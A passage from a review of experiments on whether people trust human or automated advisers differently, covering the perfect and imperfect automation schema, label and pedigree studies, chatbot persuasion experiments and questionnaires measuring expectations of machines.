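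*Leading the Convoy* counts choosing the third route as relying on one's own reasoning. This matches the idea that people compare an aid with themselves, since someone with military experience has more reason to trust their own judgment than a 19-year-old student does. But a soldier could also choose the third route because of the map, for example by reasoning that the enemy will expect convoys on the route with the fewest past attacks. The researchers would then record the soldier as having ignored the map, even though the soldier had used it and interpreted it differently than they did.

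The groups also differed in age, education and the setting in which they took part, so military experience may not fully explain the difference. With only 29 military participants, a few different choices would have changed the result. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that the students' preferences carry over to people who do this work.

### Experts and novices on both sides

None of these experiments varied how expert the advisers were said to be. An intelligence officer sounds like an expert, while a map has no obvious level of expertise, so a preference for the officer could be a preference for expertise rather than for a human adviser.

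In a later version of the task, the human and the automated adviser each had either a high or a low pedigree. Each of the 200 participants chose a route eight times, and the advisers disagreed twice. Participants tended to trust the human's information more, whatever the human's pedigree, and favoured the automated adviser only when its pedigree was much higher.

Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, report the same pattern in a similar task. They manipulated pedigree through controlled descriptions of the advisers, as in the 2007 luggage experiments. Their account is so similar to that of the study above that both may describe the same participants, so it would be unwise to count them as independent confirmations.

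If each adviser had only two levels of pedigree, the pattern looks like this:

| | Human with low pedigree | Human with high pedigree |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine with low pedigree** | Human favoured | Human favoured |
| **Machine with high pedigree** | Machine favoured | Human favoured |

The left-hand column is good evidence that pedigree matters, because the human's description stays the same while the machine's improves. Someone who compared only the expert machine with the novice human would wrongly conclude that people prefer machines.

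The two conditions in which the human and the automated adviser had the same pedigree are the best test of whether people prefer humans or machines as such. People favoured the human in both conditions. But as with the novice labels in the luggage experiments, the descriptions of the human and the machine may not have been equally impressive.

Only two of the eight decisions show which adviser a participant preferred, because the advisers agreed on the other six and following one meant following both. This gives 400 informative decisions, two from each participant. The six agreements may still have affected those decisions, since an adviser who usually agrees with another source looks more credible than one whose first recommendation conflicts with it.

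Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn also found that trust strongly predicted which adviser people followed. In the 2016 experiment, perceived risk and workload predicted trust but not route choice. The stronger link between trust and choice makes sense when advisers compete, because a small difference in trust can decide which one people follow. With a single adviser, people also have to weigh its advice against their own judgment. Merritt and colleagues examined whether trust and liking predict dependence in the same way when a human and a machine give conflicting advice about X-rays.

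### Was it the label?

In the 2016 task, the map and the officer differed in much more than their labels. The officer had a face, a voice and 30 seconds to make his case. He recommended a route directly, while students had to work out the map's recommendation themselves. The two recommendations were also for different routes and had different reasons behind them. Any of these differences could make people favour one adviser. The students' slight leaning towards the officer therefore does not show how people respond to the words "human" and "automated", and neither does the shift away from the human in the earlier experiment.

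The officer also had information that was not on the map, and he could presumably have looked at the map himself. If he had seen all the bomb sites and still recommended another route, it would be reasonable to think he knew something important. A participant could therefore follow the officer while believing that every symbol on the map was accurate.

The pedigree versions solve part of this problem. If people trust the same machine more when it is described more favorably, and nothing else about the machine or its advice changes, the description must be responsible. But to attribute the overall preference for the human to the source label, the experimenters would also have to present both recommendations in the same form and make them equally convincing.

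Swapping the recommendations can separate the effect of the adviser's label from people's preference for a route. Suppose that 70% of people would choose route A over route B for their own reasons, and that a human label adds five percentage points to whichever route the human recommends. If the human always recommends A, 75% of participants take the human's route, which looks like a strong preference for humans. If the human recommends B, only 35% take it. The average of the two versions is 55%, five points above the 50% expected if the label had no effect. Both advisers would need to use the same short written message, because a video could add its own effect in either version.

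### What a choice between advisers reveals

Even a perfectly matched experiment would mainly reveal which adviser people thought was better. Suppose a participant believes that the map is right about the safest route with probability a and the officer with probability b. The participant has no other information, thinks the advisers' errors are independent, and assumes that a wrong adviser is equally likely to pick either of the other two routes. When the advisers disagree, the odds that the map's route is the safest, compared with the officer's, are

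[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [b / (1 − b)]

The odds are above 1 whenever a is greater than b. The best choice therefore depends only on which adviser seems more reliable, as long as at least one of them is right more than a third of the time. The table gives the probabilities for three invented participants.

| Believes the map is right | Believes the officer is right | Map's route is safest | Officer's route is safest | Third route is safest |
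|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 84% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 16% | 84% | Under 1% |

The participant who expects the map to be almost perfect and the one who expects it to fail four times in ten both take the map's route. The third participant takes the officer's route despite believing that the map is right 95% of the time. Preferring the machine is therefore no evidence of a perfect automation schema, since people can prefer a mediocre machine to a slightly worse human. The calculation also suggests that the military participants who took the third route were using their own knowledge. Someone relying on the advisers alone should take that route only if they think both are worse than a random guess.

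A preference for the human is more informative. Someone who expects a machine to make almost no errors should side with a human only if they expect the human to make even fewer. It seems unlikely that most people expect this of a human with a low pedigree. But participants favoured the human when both advisers had a low pedigree, which counts against the schema's claim about initial expectations. This evidence is modest, because participants may have had reasons other than accuracy to follow a human, such as wanting a person to share the responsibility if the convoy came under attack.

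The preference for humans also contrasts with Madhavan's luggage results, in which people depended more on a novice machine than on a novice human. People may think that computers are good at finding shapes in an image but that judging an enemy's intentions takes a person. They may also respond differently when they compare the two advisers directly, because the comparison draws attention to what a human can know and a machine can't. The tasks differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right, but a stereotype about machines in general should have led people to favour the machine in both tasks.

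To find out how people react to errors, an experimenter would have to let them make many decisions and tell them after each one whether the convoy got through. Pearson and colleagues recommend studying failures by both kinds of adviser, since each can fail in its own way. An experiment on a different task gives a hint that the schema may not predict the results well. Operators worked with either two human teammates or two robots. After a teammate made an obvious error, operators were less likely to agree with a human's next recommendation than with a robot's, although the schema predicts a larger drop in agreement with the robot.

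## Later tests with aids labelled AI, human expert or human novice

The convoy participants chose between advisers without seeing either one fail, but Rieger, Roesler and Manzey centred their 2022 experiments on an adviser's failure. They expected artificial intelligence (AI) to strengthen the perfect automation schema, because people might think it more expert than an ordinary program and so be more disappointed when it erred. Their human adviser was an experienced colleague, whereas the students at Cameron University had compared a machine with another student.

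### Three tasks and one obvious failure

Each of the three experiments took about ten minutes online. Participants read that they would get recommendations from an AI, a decision support system or a colleague. The instructions described the AI as an innovative technology based on deep neural networks, the decision support system as a well-established program with a fixed algorithm, and the colleague as having considerable experience with similar cases. All participants read that their adviser was more than 90% reliable.

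Participants then made ten decisions. On each trial they studied the case for at least five seconds, saw the recommendation and then entered their own answer. Half received ten correct recommendations, while the other half received an obviously wrong one on the seventh trial.

In the first experiment, participants decided how much to lend to fictional applicants. The adviser failed by recommending a full loan for someone with no job and a lot of debt. In the second, participants estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was brighter than a cutoff, since the bright areas could be malignant. The adviser failed by giving an estimate of 8%, which counted as safe, for an image that was 59% bright. The third experiment used the same percentages, but participants estimated the share of orange pixels in pictures of containers at a chemical plant.

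Participants trusted the human most in all three tasks, even though the last two amount to measuring how much of a picture has a certain brightness or colour, which computers do extremely well. If people believe that machines are nearly perfect, that belief should be most likely to appear in those two tasks.

| | Loans | X-rays | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 281 | 268 | 274 |
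| Trust in the human expert (0 to 100) | 84.7 | 82.6 | 78.8 |
| Trust in the AI | 76.4 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Trust in the decision support system | 78.3 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| Perceived reliability, all labels together | 84.7% | 77.0% | 74.6% |
| Trust after a failure, compared with no failure | 3.8 points lower (p = 0.053) | Lower (p = 0.011) | Lower (p < 0.016) |

Participants gave these ratings only after the tenth trial, so the ratings do not measure initial trust. The closest measure comes from participants who saw no failure, but they had already watched the adviser get ten cases right. Everyone was also told that the adviser was more than 90% reliable, which probably reduced any difference in what they expected from each label. The experiments are therefore better suited to testing how people react to an error than what they expect beforehand.

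None of the three experiments found that people forgave the human more readily than the machines. The failure also did not make people detectably harder on the decision support system, which had a fixed algorithm, than on the AI. It should have done so if people punish a program because they think it will repeat its errors.

In the loan task, participants trusted the colleague eight points more than the AI, but the label made no detectable difference to how closely they followed the recommendations. Participants who experienced the failure strayed further from the recommended loans than those who did not, by an average of 3,905 compared with 2,601. But this measure covers all ten trials, so it seems to include the bad recommendation itself. Someone who sensibly rejected that one and accepted the other nine would still appear to depend less on the adviser.

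Rieger, Roesler and Manzey also excluded 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong advice exactly, because it was unclear whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. The exclusion was reasonable, but it removed people only from the groups that saw a failure, presumably including some of the most trusting. If one label led more people to follow the wrong advice than another did, excluding them would have distorted the comparison of forgiveness.

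### Would the experiments have detected a harsher reaction to machines?

As the earlier calculation for 50 trials showed, a high starting estimate falls further than a low one even when people treat all errors alike. Comparing people who saw a failure with people who did not avoids this problem. Under the same updating rule, if the starting estimate m is worth 20 trials, the estimate after ten more is

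no failure: (20m + 10) / 30

one failure: (20m + 9) / 30

The difference is 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points, for any value of m. In the loan task, participants estimated the adviser's reliability at 86.4% if they saw no failure and 82.7% if they saw one. This 3.7-point gap is close to the rule's prediction, although the figure of 20 trials is invented.

Suppose that people count a machine's error twice, as the schema might lead them to. If their estimate for the machine started at 93%, it would end at 95.3% without a failure and 89.0% with one. The failure would lower the final estimate by 6.3 points for the machine and 3.3 for the human, a difference of only three points.

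The loan experiment had about 47 people for each combination of label and failure, and their reliability ratings had a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the failure lowered ratings of the two machines by three points more than ratings of the human, the experiment would miss the difference more than four times in five. It could reliably detect only a difference of about ten points or more. Three experiments with the same outcome make a dramatic collapse of trust in machines unlikely, at least after one error, but they can't rule out that people judge machines somewhat more harshly than humans.

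A single error is also a milder test than the dozens that the weaker aid made in the 2007 luggage experiment. Perhaps people excuse one strange recommendation from a program but not a long series.

### Adding the human novice

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, improved on this design by comparing an AI with both a human expert and a human novice, and by letting the adviser recover. Each participant in their online experiment did a simulated medical X-ray task with support that carried one of the three labels. The support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again.

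People trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the human novice least. Their ratings of reliability ran in the same order.

The AI label did better than the human novice label, as in Dzindolet's peer comparison, and worse than the human expert label, which explains much of the conflict between the older and newer results. Lerch and colleagues' 1997 comparison had already provided some evidence of this. The three-label experiment has the advantage that all its comparisons use the same task and the same errors.

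Trust fell and recovered in the usual way, and Rieger, Kugler and colleagues found no difference in forgiveness between the three labels. If people had judged the AI's errors especially harshly, trust in it should have fallen relative to trust in the novice in the imperfect phase and been slow to recover. The final phase tests for this slow recovery, which is the schema's most distinctive prediction.

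Other accounts don't explain the results much better. If people punish experts who disappoint them, they should have been hardest on the human expert. If they expect machines to repeat their errors, they should have been slowest to forgive the AI, unless they thought it would learn from its errors. The results fit more easily with simple updating, in which people weigh errors alike whatever their source. But finding no detectable differences doesn't prove that people weighed errors this way.

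The results are less clear for behaviour. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues measured it alongside trust, and both declined with the errors and recovered afterwards. But they report the order of expert, AI and novice for trust and perceived reliability, not for behaviour. Participants did not necessarily follow the expert most and the novice least, especially since the loan task had already produced a difference in trust without one in behaviour.

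The experimenters also included only one kind of AI. An AI described as a prototype might have scored below the human novice, and one with an outstanding record might have matched the expert. People may have ranked the three advisers simply by how competent they sounded, with the AI between the two humans. To separate the effect of expertise from that of source, the experimenters would have needed both expert and novice versions of the AI, as in the 2007 luggage experiment.

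### The imperfect automation schema

The researchers call the new pattern an "imperfect automation schema". *Imperfect Automation Schema*, a short glossary entry by Rieger, Manzey and colleagues, defines it as lower trust in AI-based support than in human support. Trust in both follows the same pattern, falling after a failure and slowly recovering as the adviser gives correct recommendations, but trust in the AI stays below trust in human experts throughout.

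The perfect automation schema is a belief that is supposed to explain how people react to errors. Although its name suggests the opposite belief, the imperfect automation schema is defined as a description of trust ratings. It doesn't specify what people believe about machines or why they trust them less.

The evidence is mixed on whether people trust machines less because they expect them to make more errors than human experts. The three-label experiment fits this explanation, since people perceived the AI as less reliable than the expert. In the loan task, however, people trusted the colleague more but thought all three advisers about equally reliable, so their lower trust in machines had little to do with how many errors they thought the machines made.

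Perceived responsibility may be part of the explanation. In the X-ray task, participants rated how much each adviser takes responsibility for its actions on a seven-point scale, giving the human 5.07, the AI 2.68 and the decision support system 2.99. The gaps were similar in the other two tasks. When asked "How much do you trust your adviser?", people might reasonably consider whether the adviser would own up to a mistake, as well as how often it makes one.

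Participants' preference reversed when Rieger, Roesler and Manzey asked whether they would want this kind of adviser alone to judge their own case. For loans, average willingness out of seven was 3.68 for the AI, 3.93 for the decision support system and 2.79 for the human. The researchers suggest that people who are being judged care more about objectivity and freedom from bias. Dijkstra and colleagues similarly found that people thought expert systems more objective than human advisers. This is hard to reconcile with a general belief that machines perform badly.

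Lower trust in machines does appear outside these tasks. *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (Kares, 2023) tested decisions about hiring and bonuses, which involved no images. People trusted fully automated support less than human support, but they trusted a combination of the two about as much as a human alone. Some participants saw a preselection made up mostly of men, and their reaction to this possible bias did not depend on who or what had produced it. The lower trust and the equal reaction to a failure both match the imperfect schema.

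*Label Over Logic?* (2026) found something similar when people judged the reasoning in comments. They trusted comments labelled as human more than comments labelled as AI, by 0.76 points (p < 0.001). They also trusted comments labelled as human with AI assistance more than those labelled as AI alone, but comments labelled as AI with human assistance earned no such advantage. People seem to have cared mostly about who the main author was, but they also misremembered the label for AI with human assistance most often. Only 67% identified it correctly, compared with 82% across all the labels.

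That figure matters for every experiment of this kind, because participants who forget or disbelieve a label can't respond to it, and the measured differences between labels will therefore be smaller than the true ones. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey used attention checks to make sure that participants knew which adviser they had, but they concede that nobody can know how many believed it. Disbelief makes the large trust gap more impressive, and it makes the lack of a difference in forgiveness weaker evidence that none exists.

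In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated correct diagnostic advice as better when it was labelled as coming from an AI than when it was labelled as coming from a human radiologist. This contradicts the claim that people generally trust AI less than human experts. All the advice was correct, so the experiment didn't test how the physicians would react to a mistake.

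### Identifying aircraft with an algorithm or an analyst

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) varied both source and pedigree, which the three-label experiment could not do. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy from the taper and tips of its wings and the shape of its tail. They had 10 or 7 seconds, and the image was partly obscured. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

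The adviser, an algorithm or a human analyst, was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained, much like an expert or novice label. Its recommendations were right or wrong at random, so the advice was no better under one description than the other.

The experimenters gave this task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a 2022 survey of nine countries. The table shows how often people changed their answer.

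| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Extensively tested and trained | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Still being tested and trained | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference in either group. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had extensive training (p < 0.001), as would be expected if they cared about the adviser's expertise but not whether it was human. None of the differences among the public was statistically significant.

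The exact switching rates are uncertain. The paper's summary statistics put overall switching at 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, but the rates in the table are about half as large and can't average to those totals. The comparisons between labels still hold if the cause of the discrepancy affected all the conditions alike.

Kahn and colleagues also asked participants whether AI is more accurate than humans. More of the public agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 percentage points, while more of the cadets disagreed than agreed, by 6.9 points. These answers measure general expectations and hardly predict behaviour, since the public took the AI's advice about as often as the analyst's.

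Members of the public were right on only 52% of the practice trials, so if they had expected an extensively tested AI to be nearly perfect, they should have adopted its answer almost every time it disagreed with theirs. A binary recommendation that is right at random disagrees with a person's first answer half of the time, so they would have switched on about half of the trials. Even the higher switching rate was only 23%. They may not have realised how badly they were doing, though, and people who have already given an answer often stick to it.

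The experiment tracked people's initial answers and revisions but did not examine how they reacted after the adviser made a mistake. It therefore tests only the schema's claim about expectations, not its claims about errors and recovery.

### What could explain the difference from the early studies?

Rieger, Roesler and Manzey ran their experiments about two decades after the soldier-detection experiments, and people's view of machines may have changed in that time. Publicity about chatbots that invent facts can't explain the lower trust, because the experiments published in 2022 ran between November 2020 and April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The image of AI in particular is not a good explanation either, because participants trusted an old-fashioned program with fixed rules about as little as they trusted a neural network.

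The change of human adviser explains the reversed preference better than a general loss of faith in computers since the earlier tests. Such a loss is possible, because most people have now used satellite navigation, spelling correction and voice assistants for years and have seen all of them fail. But if it were the main cause, trust in the AI should also have dropped below trust in a human novice, and modern participants still trusted the AI more.

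The same comparison is evidence against online samples as the explanation. Online participants may be less attentive than students in a laboratory, and they may find it harder to believe that a colleague is examining a case in five seconds. Either problem would reduce the differences between labels, but neither would turn a preference for machines into a preference for human experts. Samples still matter, because the cadets and the public differed in how much they responded to the adviser's training, and physicians preferred an AI's advice whereas lay people preferred a human's.

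The gap between the human and the AI was widest in the X-ray task, at 17 points. Rieger, Roesler and Manzey suspected that the medical setting might have made people want a human involved, because the scans came with the patient's name, age, job and family status. They removed all personal details in the chemical plant task, and the gap was still 12 points. In the loan task, which had the most personal information, it was only 8. Since the gap also appeared in these two non-medical tasks, the medical setting can't have created it, though it may have widened it in the X-ray task.

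None of these explanations addresses the second part of the conflict, that some early studies found a sharper reaction to machine errors and the later ones did not. The number and timing of errors are more plausible causes of this difference, as is feedback. Madhavan's participants learned after every bag whether they had been right, while participants in the loan task had to notice for themselves that lending to an unemployed person with heavy debts was a bad idea.

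### When advice gradually gets worse

One set of experiments between the two periods did find that people lost trust in a machine more easily than in a human. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. The advice became gradually less reliable over many trials, rather than including one bizarre mistake.

Trust held up better the more human the adviser seemed, and the difference was larger when there was more uncertainty. De Visser and colleagues report that the differences between advisers largely disappeared when the advisers also used human-like behaviour to repair trust.

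The first result supports the schema's claim that errors damage trust in machines more than trust in people, but it doesn't show that a belief in perfection is responsible. The avatar was a machine too, so a schema about machines should have applied to it as much as to the plain computer. Its face evidently reduced the loss of trust to some extent. That fits better with the idea that people are kinder to advisers who seem like them, which was also one possible reading of Prahl and Van Swol's experiment.

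The disappearance of the differences suggests a similar explanation. An adviser that acknowledges a mistake gives people a reason to expect improvement. If people had doubted that a computer could improve but assumed that a human could, the acknowledgement would help the computer more and close the gap. This is again the fixed-cause account, which does not require anyone to have expected perfection.

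In these experiments, however, the researchers deliberately changed how the agents looked and behaved as well as how they were labelled, so the results can't be compared directly with those of experiments in which only a description changed. An animated face might hold people's attention or make it awkward to reject advice, whatever they believe about its source, and the word "human" on its own may have much less effect.

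The website OwnYourAI summarises two studies in which a simple apology from an AI failed to restore people's confidence in its advice or their use of it. When an AI and a human expert each made a noticeable error and apologised, people reduced the weight they gave to the AI's advice more than the weight they gave to the expert's. This weight is a measure of behaviour, based on how far people move their own estimates towards the advice. Confidence in the advice did not fall detectably further for the AI than for the expert.

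The account is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the experiments above. In it, the label affected behaviour but not opinions, the reverse of the loan task. The result also resembles those from Cameron University, where students spoke well of the machine but still rejected it more often. If it is right, experimenters who rely on trust ratings could miss a harsher reaction to machines that shows only in behaviour. It doesn't isolate the effect of the error, since people may have reacted to an apology from a machine as insincere.

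### Advisers without labels

Several experiments now measure trust in chatbots over repeated advice. They resemble source-label experiments but have a different design. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared human advisers with GPT-5, a large language model. Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of these with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. After each conversation, participants learned the correct answer.

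The language model persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. An adviser's record also affected persuasion more when the adviser was the model. When the model had been right in all four earlier conversations, it persuaded people in 90% of the final conversations in which they disagreed with it, compared with 55% when it had been right in only two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

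With an adviser that was right half the time, agreement with the model fell from 74% in the first conversation to 55% in the last, while agreement with humans fell from 50% to 45%. The model's high start and steep fall resemble what the schema predicts, but the label did not cause them, because the instructions called both "an advisor". The two also sent different messages, and the model's were about four times as long. The comparison therefore shows how people respond to a fluent program or to another volunteer. Agreement with the model was still higher in the last conversation, so there was no reversal.

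Participants guessed afterwards whether they had been talking to a human or an AI. Nearly everyone who had talked to the model recognised it, but 53% of those who had talked to a human also believed that their adviser was an AI. Among this second group, the belief made no detectable difference to whether the adviser persuaded them (51% and 47%, p = 0.64). This is weaker evidence than an actual label would provide, because participants were not randomly assigned these beliefs and being persuaded may have influenced their guesses.

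Another of their experiments gives more evidence about initial expectations, because some participants had no conversation and saw only a single line in which "The LLM Assistant" gave an answer. Their confidence in their own answers to these questions had averaged 87%, and only about 30% switched when the first such hint contradicted them. In the conversations, the model persuaded 61% to 74% of people at the start. Much of its early success must therefore have come from its arguments rather than its name.

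When a question has two possible answers, people should switch to the assistant's answer if they think it is more likely to be right than their own. Someone who is 87% sure of their answer should switch if they think the assistant is right 99% of the time, but not if they think it is right 80% of the time. Most participants kept their own answers. Some were no doubt too certain to switch even for a near-perfect adviser, and the instructions called the assistant experimental, which may have lowered expectations. After a series of wrong hints, with feedback on each, agreement fell from 29% to 4%. No group received the same hints from a human, so it is unclear whether participants would have kept more trust in a person with that record.

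## Questionnaires that measure the expectation of perfect machines

Most of the experiments so far compared groups who had read different descriptions of an aid. Researchers have also asked individuals what they believe about machines, then checked whether the answers predict how each person reacts when an aid fails. This approach treats the perfect automation schema as a trait that some people have more strongly than others. If only a minority had it, group averages could hide it.

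Dzindolet and colleagues first inferred the schema from a mismatch between students' forecasts and their choices, without scoring how strongly each student held it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* nevertheless credits them with observing that users with stronger schemas lost more trust after errors. Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015) developed a questionnaire in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema* because no measure of the schema existed.

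### Two beliefs that need not go together

The questionnaire has ten statements, and people rate how much they agree with each. Some statements measure high expectations, such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions." The rest measure all-or-none belief, such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken."

The statements about expectations range from the strong claim that automated systems "have 100% perfect performance" to the much weaker claim that they "rarely make mistakes". Someone who expects 14 errors in 200 slides could reject the first and accept the second, so a fairly high score doesn't necessarily mean that a person expects perfection. The all-or-none statements are about what an error means, so even someone who thinks half the machines in their office are broken could agree with all of them.

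In two studies, Huber and colleagues had people fill in the questionnaire, work with imperfect automated aids and report their trust. People with stronger all-or-none belief lost more trust after the aid made errors, but high expectations did not predict the loss. The two beliefs were only weakly correlated (0.05 in one sample and 0.38 in the other). Huber and colleagues suggest that the two are separate constructs, and that all-or-none belief may be the better measure of the schema.

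This is awkward for the original idea, which needs both beliefs. Suppose someone thinks that an aid either works perfectly or is broken, and that a broken aid is right half the time. If they are 86% sure that the aid works, they will forecast 93% accuracy, which was also the average forecast among students at Cameron University. After the first error, they will be certain that the aid is broken and lower their estimate to 50%.

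The table compares this person with three others. Two of them revise their estimates gradually, using the earlier updating rule with a starting estimate that counts as much as 20 trials. All the numbers except the 93% are invented.

| | Forecast at the start | Estimate after one error | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-none belief, 86% sure the aid works | 93% | 50% | 43 points |
| All-or-none belief, 20% sure the aid works | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
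| Gradual updating, high expectations | 93% | 89% | 4 points |
| Gradual updating, low expectations | 60% | 57% | 3 points |

Under the original schema, trust collapses after an error only when a person holds both high expectations and all-or-none beliefs. High expectations alone lead to a small loss of trust, and people with all-or-none beliefs but low expectations have little trust to lose. The best test of the schema is therefore whether people who score high on both scales lose much more trust than everyone else. Such people may be rare. If a fifth of people held each belief strongly and the two were unrelated, only one person in 25 would hold both.

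The result for all-or-none belief also needs some caution, because the statements nearly describe the reaction they are supposed to predict. A person who says that a system is broken if it makes an error, and then trusts a system less after seeing it err, is just being consistent. The questionnaire could still help an employer find operators who are likely to abandon an aid, but it doesn't explain why they react that way. The fixed-cause account would fit the result just as well, since a broken machine will presumably go on making errors.

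### High trust and loss of trust

Three later studies seemed to find the opposite. People with higher expectations trusted the machine more, while all-or-none belief was unrelated to trust. Two of the studies used a simulator in which people worked with a robot, and the third surveyed F-16 pilots about a system that takes control of the aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground. The researchers concluded that high expectations could be a useful measure for research on trust, although in 2015 the high-expectations scale had failed to predict falls in trust.

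The two sets of results don't have to conflict, because how much someone trusts a machine is separate from how much trust they lose when it fails. High expectations should raise trust in a system that people know little about, while all-or-none belief gives people no reason to distrust a system until they think it has made a mistake.

In another survey, 74 operational F-16 pilots said how comfortable they would be with aircraft systems that monitored them in various ways. Pilots with stronger all-or-none belief were less comfortable with a system that assessed their mental alertness and with one that changed its behaviour in response to their brain activity, even though they hadn't seen either system fail. Perhaps they doubted that such a system could work perfectly and thought an imperfect one would be useless. But the survey tested 14 correlations, between two beliefs and seven kinds of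 monitoring, so one or two could easily be significant by chance.

### Most people reject the statements

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* used the questionnaire with 475 online workers. Their answers could range from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| | High expectations | All-or-none belief |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.65 | 2.70 |
| Standard deviation | 0.68 | 0.75 |
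| Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Correlation with a general tendency to trust machines | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| Correlation with reluctance to monitor automation | 0.26 | 0.05 |

Both averages are below the midpoint of 3. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, about 2% of people averaged 4 ("agree") or more on high expectations, and about 4% did on all-or-none belief. Although these people rejected the claim that machines are nearly perfect, they were quite willing to trust them. They averaged 3.92 on a scale of their general tendency to trust machines, which includes the statement "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to".

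Agreement with general statements about automation is more direct evidence for the schema's first claim than a forecast for a single task. But a word like "always" makes a statement easy to reject, even for someone who would be surprised by a machine's mistake. The statements also concern automation in general, and these workers mostly knew everyday kinds such as in-car navigation. A person might think that cash machines are almost perfect and voice assistants are hopeless, so a single score can't show whether they would expect much from a knife detector.

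The questionnaire also worked less well than in 2015. The answers within each scale were not consistent enough, and the assumed two-factor structure fitted them poorly. The two factors correlated at 0.60, far above the earlier 0.05 and 0.38, so the two beliefs may be less separate than they first appeared.

One possible cause is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which would raise their scores on both scales. Reverse-worded statements would have offset this habit, but the researchers had dropped them because they worked badly. Huber and colleagues had dropped them too, so their absence doesn't explain why the correlation was so much higher in 2019.

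### Expecting more and checking less

The main purpose of the 2019 research was to measure complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. An existing questionnaire, by then about 25 years old, mostly measured trust in particular machines, with statements such as "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." The new questionnaire has ten statements that don't mention specific technologies. These statements turned out to form two scales, one about using automation to lighten a workload and the other about whether automation is worth monitoring.

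Scores on the older questionnaire correlated much more strongly with high expectations (0.38) than with all-or-none belief (0.11). A correlation of 0.38 is too low for the questionnaires to be measuring the same thing, but it suggests that high expectations are partly a favourable attitude to machines.

The workers also imagined being very busy while, for example, riding in a self-driving car, and said how often they would check the system. People with higher expectations said they would check less often (a correlation of −0.25). When the researchers considered the older questionnaires together, high expectations was the only scale with a statistically significant relationship to checking. They call this measure of checking "complacency", but the answers run from "never" to "constantly", so higher scores seem to mean more checking.

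If people behave as they say they would, those who expect the most from a machine will also miss the most of its errors outside the laboratory. In a luggage-screening experiment with feedback after every bag, all participants learn about the errors, whatever they expected. A person with high expectations might therefore lose trust quickly in an experiment but remain complacent for years at work.

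### When an aid gets better as well as worse

If high expectations make people unforgiving, people who have them should react strongly when a machine gets worse and weakly when it improves. Pop (2013) tested a similar prediction in the thesis *Individual differences in the calibration of trust in automation*. 176 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, with an automated aid whose reliability varied. Pop also measured how trustworthy they expected automation to be, which is not quite the same as expecting it to be perfect.

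People who expected automation to be trustworthy adjusted their trust better, responding more to both improvements and declines in the aid's reliability. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), a journal article about the same task, reports the same result with 225 participants. The two samples probably overlap, so counting the results as separate confirmations would be unwise.

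Only the steeper fall fits the schema. The overall pattern looks more like the behaviour of someone who tracks the aid's performance and changes their mind in either direction. But greater sensitivity is not always an advantage. A person whose estimate drops from 90% to 40% when the aid's reliability drops from 90% to 70% has overreacted.

Pop traced the difference to how people explained the aid's errors. Those with high expectations blamed the situation more than the automation. In the journal article, the difference disappeared when the experimenters changed what participants saw as the cause of the errors. This experimental result is stronger evidence than a correlation.

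People who excuse an aid's errors are also more sensitive to its decline, perhaps because they have more reason to keep watching it. A screener who blames a missed knife on a cluttered bag has a reason to track which bags the aid handles well. One who decides that the program is no good has little reason to keep watching it, and may not notice when it improves. Dismissing the program this way is close to all-or-none belief, so the people who expected the most from automation seem to have reacted in the least all-or-none way.

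The article recommends encouraging people to attribute errors to causes outside the automation. Dzindolet and colleagues found that explanations can also lead people to trust an aid more than it deserves. Explanations may therefore help only if people can use them to recognise when the aid is likely to fail, though these experiments don't establish whether that is so.

### Attitudes towards two advisers

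A questionnaire about a specific aid should predict what people do with it better than one about machines in general. Drzakowski's luggage study offers some support for this. Students' trust in their automatic screener and their feelings about it both affected how much they used and monitored it, while their conscientiousness and extraversion had no detectable effect.

Even specific attitudes may stop predicting whose advice people follow as a task goes on. Merritt and colleagues gave participants an X-ray task with two advisers, an automated aid and a supposed human, and compared each person's attitudes to the two. Among participants who used the advice at all, those who liked the automation more than the human shifted towards it during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust predicted whose advice they followed.

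By then, participants had worked with both advisers and could judge them on more than first impressions. If attitudes towards these two advisers no longer predicted behaviour, a general expectation about machines would probably not have predicted it either. All-or-none belief could be an exception, because it should matter only once people see an error.

### A newer questionnaire and AI

Gibson, Capiola and colleagues rewrote the schema questionnaire because its scales had been inconsistent. Their two new scales were more consistent, but were only about as good as the old ones at predicting how trustworthy people found a system, whether they intended to rely on it and whether they endorsed its use.

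That isn't very surprising, because raising a scale's internal consistency from 0.64 to 0.80 would be expected to raise a correlation of 0.30 with some outcome to only about 0.34. All three outcomes were also opinions or intentions, and earlier experiments with aids show that these can differ from what people do.

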